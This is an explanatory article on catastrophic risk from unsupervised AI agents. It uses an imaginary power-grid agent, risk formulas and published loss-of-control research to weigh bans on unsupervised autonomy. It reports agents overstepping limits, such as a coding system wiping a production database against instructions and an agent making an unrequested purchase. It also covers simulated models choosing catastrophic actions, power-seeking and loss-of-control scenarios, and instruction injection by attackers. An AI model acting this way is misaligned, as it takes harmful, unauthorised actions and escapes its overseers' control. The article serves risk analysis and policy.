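# Catastrophic risk from AI agents: deployment, permissions, model behaviour and the case for banning unsupervised autonomy

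## What it means for an AI agent to act unsupervised

An AI agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over many steps by acting through software tools. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can also run code, send an email, place an order or change a setting on a machine. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations that have started to give agents complex tasks with little human supervision. The attraction is cheap and flexible automation, though it is often less predictable.

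Catastrophic risk from AI agents is the possibility that an agent's action kills many people or does damage on a national scale. For that to happen, people must deploy the agent, it must have the power to do the harmful thing, and it must then do it, so the probability is a product of three chances. Some people want to ban unsupervised agents from weapons, power grids and medicine. Others would rather limit agents' permissions, or oppose a ban outright. Part of the dispute is over the word "unsupervised", which people use for quite different arrangements. An imaginary agent in the control room of a regional electricity grid can illustrate the differences.

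### How an agent works

Suppose a transmission line fails and its neighbour starts to carry more current than it should. The operator asks the agent to bring the neighbour back under its limit. Software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, assembles a text containing the request, the latest voltages and flows, and a list of tools with instructions for using them. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, a short passage that names a tool and gives its inputs. The call might request a calculation of how power would flow if a certain line were open. The scaffolding detects the call, runs the calculation and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces its next call, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the scaffolding reaches a cap on the number of rounds.

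Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, write the record after *t* rounds as

(x, thought₁, action₁, observation₁, …, thoughtₜ, actionₜ, observationₜ),

where x is the original request. Each action depends on the observations before it, so nobody can list the steps in advance. The model itself produces nothing but text. A breaker (the switch that connects or disconnects a line) moves only because ordinary software takes that text and executes it, and this software is where people can insert a check.

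Rojas and colleagues built several grid agents and published samples of the agents' work. In one, the user tells the agent to disconnect a line in a small test network. The agent saves a copy of the network, disconnects the line, runs a power-flow calculation and checks the voltages. Two junctions have voltages above the limit of 1.05 times nominal, at 1.07 and 1.09. In the next round, the agent lowers the settings of two generators, recalculates and finds no violations.

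All of this took place in a simulator. The agent cleared every violation in 17 of 39 test scenarios, while the same kind of model with one attempt and no loop did so in 3. The researchers counted a repair only if a fresh simulation confirmed it, regardless of what the agent reported. The agent did worse on larger networks, succeeding in 8 of 13 scenarios on a network of 14 junctions and 3 of 13 on one with 57. A real regional grid is far larger. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

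### Capability, tendency, affordance and permission

A model's capability is what it can do when people test it under the best conditions. Its tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is what it is disposed to do in realistic use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

To find out whether the grid agent could black out the region, testers would give it a realistic simulator, the best prompts they can devise and many attempts. This measures the agent's capability, but not its tendency to open those breakers in normal operation, under the prompts and safeguards the utility actually uses. A very capable agent might never cause a blackout, while a much weaker one that couldn't plan a blackout might still cause one by habitually acting on stale readings. The 17 repairs out of 39 are best read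 as a lower bound on capability, because Rojas and colleagues used a general-purpose model without extra training for the task.

What an agent can achieve in practice also depends on its affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or channel through which an agent can affect the world, such as internet access or a link to a control system. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way. The grid agent may have a network link to the breakers but permission only to read whether they are open or closed. A utility could also authorise the agent to switch lines but never build the link it needs to do so. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can reach a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any.

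Engineers similarly distinguish read tools, which fetch or compute information, from write tools, which change something, for example by sending a control command or submitting a market bid. Rojas and colleagues want safeguards such as simulation, rule checks or human confirmation before a write tool acts.

A tool can greatly change what an agent can do even if it changes nothing in the outside world. On a test power network with 118 junctions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misjudged the flow on each line by about 99 megawatts on average when it worked from the prompt alone, but by only 0.0025 megawatts when it could use a standard power-flow program. A utility that evaluates the model alone and then connects it to such a program has not measured what the deployed system can do.

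The difference between affordance and permission also matters for security. A permission is usually a setting, which someone can change by mistake or with stolen credentials. An absent connection is harder to misuse. Nine government agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), address this in joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as dams, factories and power stations. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), recommends pushing data out of the control network for the AI to use, without giving the AI a standing route back in. An agent set up this way can analyse data from a power grid but has no path to the grid's breakers.

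### Who is watching

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person choosing or approving each action. Reid and colleagues treat it largely as a matter of design, so the same model can be highly autonomous in one control room and barely autonomous in another. Some analysts grade autonomy in numbered levels, but three arrangements are enough for the grid.

In the most cautious arrangement, known as human in the loop, the agent proposes opening a power line, the screen shows its reasons and a simulated result, and the line opens only after the operator confirms. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model suited to that role. The paper trains the model to suggest which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk, and presents it as an aid to control-room operators, who work under tight time limits.

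An operator is "on the loop" when the agent sends its own commands while the operator watches them on a live display and can stop the agent.

An agent can also run with nobody watching, leaving a person to read the logs afterwards. The research system *Grid-Agent* (2025) shows how little needs to change for this to happen. Its planning model must answer only with a machine-readable list of tool calls, which pass directly to a second agent that executes them. Software, rather than a person, checks the plan in a sandboxed copy of the network.

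A deployment is unsupervised when nobody can be expected to review and stop a consequential action before it takes effect. The agent is supervised if an operator must approve each switching action and has time to think, and unsupervised if nobody is at the desk. If an operator is only watching, the answer depends on the action. When the agent reschedules next week's maintenance, the operator has days to object. But a breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and the current has moved to other lines by the time the operator has read the entry on the screen. Closing the breaker again may limit the damage, but the action has already taken effect. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

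So the same person may be supervising the agent's scheduling but not its switching. Broad permissions can also weaken supervision. As Stix and colleagues point out, an agent with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge. At that point the human is effectively no longer supervising it.

A deployment is harder to classify when a human must approve each action but has little time to check it. Suppose an operator must click to approve every switching action, and during a storm the agent sends thirty requests a minute, which leaves two seconds for each. Nobody can check a power-flow result in two seconds, so the approvals provide almost no evidence about whether the actions are safe. Where the time is plainly too short, the deployment is unsupervised in substance, even if the procedure manual says otherwise. There is still a case for calling it supervised,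 because the agent cannot act without a click, the operator can refuse everything, and the utility could slow the queue or add staff. Such deployments are borderline because no sharp line separates two seconds from two minutes, and some actions take longer to check than others.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, draws on Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles, under which control can return to the person in the car given adequate time or warning. The brief suggests similar handover points for agents, with responsibility returning to users if they are both required and able to intervene. By that standard, an operator who has two seconds to intervene is not really in charge.

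### Catastrophic actions and high-stakes domains

A catastrophic action is a single action, or a short series of actions, that causes mass casualties or damage on a national scale. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence depends on how hard it is to stop both the agent and the harm it has already started. For example, an engineer might cut off the grid agent's access within a minute, but power lines could keep failing in a chain that the agent had already set off.

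The mildest of their three degrees is deviation, in which a system departs from what people wanted and does some damage, but people can easily stop it. One example would be an agent that opens the wrong breaker and leaves a suburb without power for twenty minutes. The Apollo report cites two real incidents that also fit: a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

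Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. On the grid, that might be a blackout across a whole region, with the agent still issuing commands while engineers struggle to remove it. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, and human extinction is the main example. A regional grid failure seems unlikely to lead to that by itself. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They classify 8 of their 12 scenarios as bounded and 4 as strict.

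The paper puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, the level at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. It was the highest economic threshold in that assessment. The threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, a closer match for an agent that opens breakers, was $100 million. A $500 million blackout would therefore be a national-level event under the assessment's infrastructure threshold but only a deviation under the paper's. The paper does say that its boundaries are not exact.

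Their method is also limited in how it treats single actions. It uses one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief. Catastrophic actions start roughly where bounded loss of control starts, but a dollar threshold is a crude test for them because an action that kills many people could fall below it.

A high-stakes domain is a field of use in which one wrong action can cause severe or irreversible harm. Stix and colleagues look for domains where malfunctions would have severe consequences and where features such as high complexity and little time to respond let a failure spread faster than people can react. A power grid meets both criteria. When one line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail in turn.

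Whether a deployment is high-stakes depends on the task as well as the setting. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system used in targeting, which is high-stakes, with one that transliterates archive documents, which is not. Likewise, an agent that switches lines for the utility is high-stakes in a way that one summarising maintenance manuals is not. Stix and colleagues list critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes environments. Medicine is harder to classify because a wrong dose can kill, but the harm does not usually spread from patient to patient the way an overload spreads along a grid. Medicine shows the second mark once one agent makes the same mistake in many hospitals before anybody notices.

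### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual measure for agents is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models and adds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

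A tenfold increase in task length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 50% success rate is also far more useful in software, where a failed attempt may only need to be rerun, than it would be on live circuit breakers.

Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A control room needs both kinds of work. Software can verify whether a switching plan keeps every line within its limits, but deciding which district should lose power first takes judgement.

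Utilities use AI for less dramatic jobs, such as deciding which equipment to maintain first and forecasting demand. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

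## Dividing the risk into deployment, permission and model behaviour

The imaginary grid agent can black out a region only if a utility installs it, the utility lets it open power lines without approval, and the agent then opens the wrong ones. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) express the same idea as a formula in an appendix to *Nuclear Deployed!*. Most of the paper describes simulations in which language models, acting as agents, could choose a nuclear strike or some other drastic step. The formula connects those simulations to real-world risk.

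### The three-factor formula

In slightly shortened notation, the formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(deployment) × P(autonomy | deployment) × P(catastrophic action | autonomy),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Deployment is the chance that people use an AI system as an agent at all. At a utility, for example, managers make that choice, but a regulator can take it away from them.

Autonomy here is the chance that a deployed agent has what it needs to carry out the catastrophic action. It covers both the agent's authority and the oversight around it, so an agent that needs an operator to approve every switching command doesn't have autonomy. Xu and colleagues hold that people control this factor too. They assume that an AI system cannot gain more autonomy by hacking, which they thought was reasonable in early 2025 but might change.

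Behaviour is the chance that an agent with this autonomy takes the catastrophic action. Developers influence it through training, but nobody sets it directly. Xu and colleagues claim only that it is greater than zero, because agents in their simulations sometimes took the action when finishing a task conflicted with avoiding harm.

Different groups control these factors, and they may never speak to each other. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes the model's behaviour to its developer, its tools and permissions to the team that installs it, approvals to operators and users, and plug-ins to whoever runs the registry they come from. A developer can train a model carefully, and a utility can still connect it to every circuit breaker in the region.

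Xu and colleagues use the formula to argue that the risk exists. If people deploy agents and give them autonomy, all three factors are positive, and so is their product. They also call the risk "non-negligible", which doesn't follow, because a product of positive numbers can be extremely small. They consider a precise estimate "neither required nor realistic" because current methods for calculating such probabilities may be miscalibrated. Showing that the risk exists doesn't require a precise estimate, but a regulator considering a ban needs at least a rough one, because permitted technologies such as passenger lifts also carry some risk.

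### Working the formula for a power grid

This example uses invented figures throughout. There are 3,000 grid operators, and 10% of them deploy an agent. Of those, 20% let it switch lines without approval. Each agent with that freedom takes a catastrophic action with a probability of 0.1% a year. For an operator picked at random, the yearly risk is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. Across 3,000 operators, that makes 0.06 expected catastrophes a year. If the agents fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.00002)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 6%. Over ten years it reaches 45% if nothing changes.

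Here is what a tenfold cut in each factor does:

| Change | Operators with an agent | Agents that switch without approval | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Deployment falls from 10% to 1% | 30 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Autonomy falls from 20% to 2% | 300 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Behaviour falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 300 | 60 | 0.006 |

Each cut brings the yearly chance down to about 0.6%, but the cuts would affect the utilities very differently. At the start, 240 of the 300 agents need approval for each switching action, and the other 60 switch freely. The cut in deployment removes 216 of the agents that need approval and 54 of those that switch freely. The cut in autonomy keeps all 300 agents and adds an approval step for 54 of the 60 that switch freely. Better model behaviour removes no agents and adds no approval steps, so it would clearly be the best option if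 anybody could be sure of it.

An inspector can count agents and read their settings, but nobody can verify a catastrophe rate of 0.1% per agent per year by inspection. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than that, operators would need about 3,000 agent-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years with 60 agents. Showing that it is no higher than 0.01% would take the same 60 agents 500 years. Developers can simulate many more years than that, but they must then argue that the agent behaves on a live grid as it did in the simulator.

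The invented 0.1% is lax by the standards of other industries. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation requirements that keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. An agent that runs all year with a 0.1% annual risk fails catastrophically about once in 8.8 million hours, more than a hundred times as often as the aviation limit allows.

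The result is also very sensitive to errors in the factors. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the expected number of catastrophes ranges from about 0.002 to 1.6 a year. The grid is fairly safe at the low end of that range, but at the high end a catastrophe is more likely than not in any given year.

### When one factor moves another

The formula applies the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the factors are independent, as long as each factor is estimated given the ones before it. Changing one factor while holding the others fixed, as the table above does, can mislead if the factors depend on each other.

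Suppose a developer halves the behaviour factor to 0.05%. Operators hear that the new model is safer, and 60% of those with an agent now let it switch without approval, up from 20%. The yearly risk per operator becomes 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.0005 = 0.00003, which is 50% higher than before, because the number of agents that can switch without approval has risen from 60 to 180. When the behaviour factor halves, the risk falls only if the share of agents with this permission less than doubles.

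The threefold response is a guess, but its direction is plausible. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to be given more permissions and more sensitive work over time because of the economic gain, and partly because the systems become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence, describes pressure on deployers to cut back on safeguards that take time or money. Dependence can also lower the risk. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects serious failures to trigger recalls, new rules and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

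Autonomy can also change a model's behaviour. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o took the catastrophic action far less often when its instructions required a supervisor's permission. The operators who grant autonomy are probably not typical either. If the 60 are mostly utilities with few staff and little testing, a failure rate the developer measured among careful customers will understate theirs.

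*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and calls this assumption "rarely justified". Accounting for correlations soon becomes laborious, because three factors have three pairs that might be correlated, five have ten, and ten have forty-five.

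A Bayesian network handles some of this. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. An analyst could draw an arrow from model behaviour to the operators' decision to grant autonomy. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop. The grid example contains one, because good behaviour leads operators to grant more autonomy, which leads to more accidents, which lead operators to take the autonomy back. An analyst would have to extend the network to represent this loop, for instance by giving each year its own copy of every variable.

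### When copies of one model fail together

The 6% figure also depends on the operators' agents failing independently. Suppose instead that all 60 agents with free rein run on the same model, and that the mistake is triggered by a rare pattern of readings that appears everywhere during the same heatwave. In this extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance each year that all 60 fail and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of failures per year is still 0.06. The chance of any catastrophe drops from 6% to 0.1%, but a catastrophe would now hit 60 grids on the same day, and the neighbouring grids that might have sent emergency power would have lost power too.

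*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how, long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether several teams could avoid shared failures by writing the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A later team repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure.

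Reid and colleagues consider the danger greatest when every agent runs on the same base model, since a single unusual input can then make all of them fail. The agents' agreement can even look like confirmation. Buying models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in some of the models' training data, which could distort these figures.

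*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If that held for power grids, each agent would fail less often with better models, but a larger share of the remaining failures would be simultaneous. It is unknown whether it does hold, since the paper does not settle whether the finding extends to other domains, and a shared forecasting error is very different from a shared decision to open a breaker. In an earlier case of correlated behaviour, the 2010 Flash Crash, human-written trading algorithms with similar rules moved together and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value.

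Shared failure also weakens the usual remedy of having a second AI check the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes layered defences as especially exposed, because they depend on the layers failing under different conditions. If the checking model misreads the same voltage pattern as the agent, it will approve the bad command.

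### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the probability of a catastrophe but not its size, so a blackout that costs $2 billion counts the same as one that kills thousands. Nuclear engineers estimate both. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sets out the three levels of a nuclear assessment: how often the reactor core suffers damage, how likely the containment is to fail and release radiation, and what the release does to people and the environment. A similar assessment of the grid would estimate whether protective equipment stops the cascade after an agent's bad command, and then how many hospitals lose power and for how long. A utility could greatly reduce the harm by making the network easy to split into islands, or by funding backup generators, without changing deployment, autonomy or behaviour.

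The formula treats supervision only as a yes-or-no condition within the autonomy factor, so the 240 operators who require approval add nothing to the 0.06. Suppose that their agents propose catastrophic actions at the same rate of 0.1% a year, and that tired approvers let one in twenty through. That adds 240 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.012 expected catastrophes a year, a fifth of the original total. If the approvers click through everything, as someone facing thirty requests a minute might, these nominally supervised agents add 0.24, four times as many as the 60 that need no approval. Conversely, an operator who watches one of those 60 agents may still stop some of its slower mistakes.

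The evidence behind the formula also leaves out plain malfunction. Xu and colleagues study agents that choose a harmful action in order to finish a task. The grid agent could also black out the region without making such a choice, by acting on a stale reading. Stix and colleagues call failures of this sort "pure malfunction" and expect some to remain even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals that people intend. In one of their examples, users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 what a very rare string of letters referred to and got an explanation of the word "distribute". An analyst could broaden the behaviour factor to cover every catastrophic action, whatever its cause. The formula would then hold, but simulations of deliberate choices would no longer be enough to estimate that factor.

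Attackers cause more trouble, because they don't need the agent to have any harmful tendency. They can plant false instructions in what it reads or steal its credentials. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares AI agents with human insiders, using guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. It notes that harm can come from people and AI working together, knowingly or not, or from an outsider who manipulates them. An average yearly rate describes the risk from attackers poorly, because an attacker would pick the utility with the weakest defences and wait for the worst day of the summer.

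### Apollo's alternative: leave the model's tendencies out

In their report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues instead divide the problem into three factors outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. They set aside what the model can do and what it tends to do. The deployment context is the task and its setting, such as switching lines in a regional control room.

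They would ideally include capabilities and tendencies, but consider them too poorly understood for policymakers to act on. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need before people could lose control of it, and about what those capabilities consist of, such as whether a system that survives on its own must be able to copy itself. There is also no agreed level at which any of these capabilities becomes dangerous. At the time, Anthropic had a threshold for AI research that depended on whether a model could do all the work of its entry-level remote researchers, while Google DeepMind's depended on whether AI had substantially sped up AI progress, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other. Capabilities that are harmless alone might also be dangerous in combination.

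Where the three-factor formula uses the chance of deployment, Apollo's scheme uses a judgement about where the agent works and what it works on. The scheme splits autonomy into affordances and permissions, and it has no factor for model behaviour. Stix and colleagues instead assume that some malfunction will eventually happen, whether from a bad goal or a fault.

From this, Stix and colleagues conclude that once a capable system has enough access to cause a loss of control, society is in a "state of vulnerability" and each deployment risks catastrophe. At the invented grid's rate of 0.06 expected catastrophes a year, held steady, the chance of at least one reaches 95% after 50 years. But if better engineering cut the rate by 30% every year, the expected total over all future years would be only 0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.2, and the chance of ever having a catastrophe would be about 18%. Stix and colleagues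 are right that nobody can guarantee a world without malfunctions, but that doesn't make a catastrophe almost certain, because the risk could shrink fast enough for the total to stay small.

In practice the two schemes often lead to the same advice. Xu and colleagues recommend acting on every factor through laws that restrict autonomous agents in high-stakes domains, isolation of agents from real controls, human oversight, and training models to refuse high-stakes decisions. Stix and colleagues would limit affordances and permissions to what the task needs, and would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. A policymaker who followed either scheme would hesitate to connect the grid agent to the breakers.

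The formula and Apollo's scheme lead to different policies when the evidence about behaviour improves. Suppose a developer brings the regulator tests in which a new model opens the wrong lines a tenth as often. Under the formula, ten times as many operators could let their agents switch freely at no extra risk. Under Apollo's scheme, the test results change little, because the agent should have only the permissions its task requires. That caution makes sense while nobody can verify a rate of 0.01% a year. But a regulator who ignores behaviour entirely gives utilities no reason to buy the safer of two models, and can't tell when a restriction is no longer needed. Stix and colleagues doubt that the restrictions will last, because restrictions make agents less useful and future systems may persuade people to lift them.

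### Other ways to divide the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the parts that Apollo leaves out. It treats loss of control as depending on an AI system's capabilities, its tendencies and its deployment environment. The environment covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access and what it is permitted to do. Criticality accounts for severity, which the three-factor formula lacks. The report assigns no probabilities to these parts, so they serve more as a checklist than as a way to calculate risk.

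Police and security services have long asked whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) applies the same questions to AI models that companies use in-house. Means corresponds to capability, motive to tendency, and opportunity to access and permissions. The paper predicts that safety arguments based on a lack of means will fail first, as models improve. In the long run, it predicts, motive will matter most, because widely used models will have both the ability and the opportunity to cause harm. Apollo's scheme sets tendencies aside, but the disagreement is partly about timing, since that scheme is for policymakers who have to act before anybody can measure motive well. The paper on internal use recommends evidence on all three questions, so that the case for safety still holds if one part of it is wrong.

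Wisakanto and colleagues start from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how a failure could develop and estimate how likely each step is. For a power grid without AI, engineers can map the generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A language model has no such parts, its behaviour can change with an update, and it may fail in ways no one had listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and to write down the assumptions behind each judgement. By that method, the risk from the invented grid agent would be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about as precise an estimate as anyone could justify.

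*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains that nuclear regulators use probabilities but also require plants to withstand a fixed set of accidents, however unlikely those accidents are. A grid regulator could similarly require that no single agent be able to black out a region, without first determining how often agents misbehave.

### Whether multiplying understates the risk

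The best-known chain of probabilities about AI is Carlsmith's. It concerns advanced systems that can make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some important tasks. Carlsmith gives six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
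3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what civilisation could become (95%).

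The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, and found that using low and high figures for the premises gave products between about 1% and 40%. Unlike the three-factor formula, this chain includes what happens after the first harmful act and allows for people regaining control. It also depends on a claim about why AI systems would seek power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that leading defences of that claim do not establish it in the strong form the argument needs. A reader who agrees should lower Carlsmith's estimate but has no reason to change the figures for the grid, because an agent can cause a blackout without seeking power.

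The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that long chains like this tend to make an event look less likely than it is, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which makes less than 2% overall. After Trump had cleared four, the same method gave 25%, while prediction markets gave about 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's point that a forecaster has to imagine what they would believe after seeing every earlier stage succeed. A candidate who has already cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to clear the fifth.

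People are also reluctant to write down high probabilities. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the markets' 75% implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, and 90% sounds overconfident to people who have read about overconfidence. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage will give a ten-stage event a probability of 11% or less. Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real, but replies that some events do require many conditions, and that reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide them. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake by listing too many routes to disaster. Someone who lists twenty and gives each an independent 5% chance will arrive at 64%.

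The three-factor formula is short, and an inspector can count two of its factors, so a reluctance to write down high numbers distorts the estimate only a little. Uncertainty about the factors distorts it more. Suppose that 10%, 20% and 0.1% are middle guesses, and that each is equally likely to be three times too low or three times too high. In half of the eight possible combinations, the expected number of catastrophes is below 0.06, but the worst case raises the average to 0.28. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, averaged in the same way, is 17%, almost three times the 6% that a regulator would get by multiplying the middle guesses.

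Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the 5% a lower bound. The 0.06 for the grid is also a lower bound, because an attacker can misuse an agent that has no harmful tendency, and a hurried operator can approve a harmful command that counts as safely supervised in the formula.

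## The case for banning unsupervised agents in high-stakes domains

Calls to ban autonomous AI mix up three demands. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the broadest demand, that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, take a similar position but define full autonomy differently. Xu and colleagues want laws restricting the deployment of autonomous decision-making agents in high-stakes domains. Stix and colleagues make the narrowest demand. They would refuse to give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and however good the safeguards.

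These demands would affect the imaginary grid agent differently. A rule about nuclear weapons would not apply to it. Under a rule for high-stakes domains, the utility could keep the agent but would have to supervise its switching. The broadest demand might ban it, depending on what "fully autonomous" means.

Only Xu and colleagues ask for legal restrictions, but not a flat prohibition. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, which they describe as requiring strict oversight of high-risk uses, and they accept that agents may sometimes have to work in high-stakes settings under human supervisors. Adewumi and colleagues leave it to developers and others in each field to decide what "responsible human oversight" requires. A law against all unsupervised agents in listed domains would therefore go further than any of these papers proposes, though its supporters could use the papers' arguments.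 The call for a ban on autonomous weapons has far more supporters. Adewumi and colleagues cite an open letter against weapons beyond meaningful human control, signed by more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers and about 27,800 other people.

### Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of the program the model controls. Here is their scale, with an invented control-room example for each level:

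| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a maintenance log |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | Sends an alarm to one desk or another |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Requests a power-flow calculation for one line |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Tries repairs until the overload clears |
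| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the model writes and runs | Writes its own switching program and runs it |

At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it can get around such limits in ways no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints". They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

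This scale measures who decides what the program does, not whether anyone is watching. If the grid agent has a ready-made tool for opening breakers and nobody is at the desk, it can black out the region even though it is only a multi-step agent. An agent that writes and runs scripts inside a sealed simulator fits the table's top level but can't open a real breaker, though the words about predefined constraints may exempt it. A ban on building fully autonomous agents would therefore miss some of the deployments that worry people most.

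*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that online platforms should admit agents that act for their users. It accepts that the concerns about autonomous agents are genuine, but maintains that an agent with authenticated credentials and a delegated scope is not "unbridled". That is a fair answer for an agent that books flights, but it is less reassuring for one on the power grid, where the delegated scope may include control of the circuit breakers.

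### Does risk grow as people give up control?

To support their position, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified 14 values that the statements appeal to and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. They conclude that it magnifies the risk for nine of the values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and increases both the risks and the benefits for the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability).

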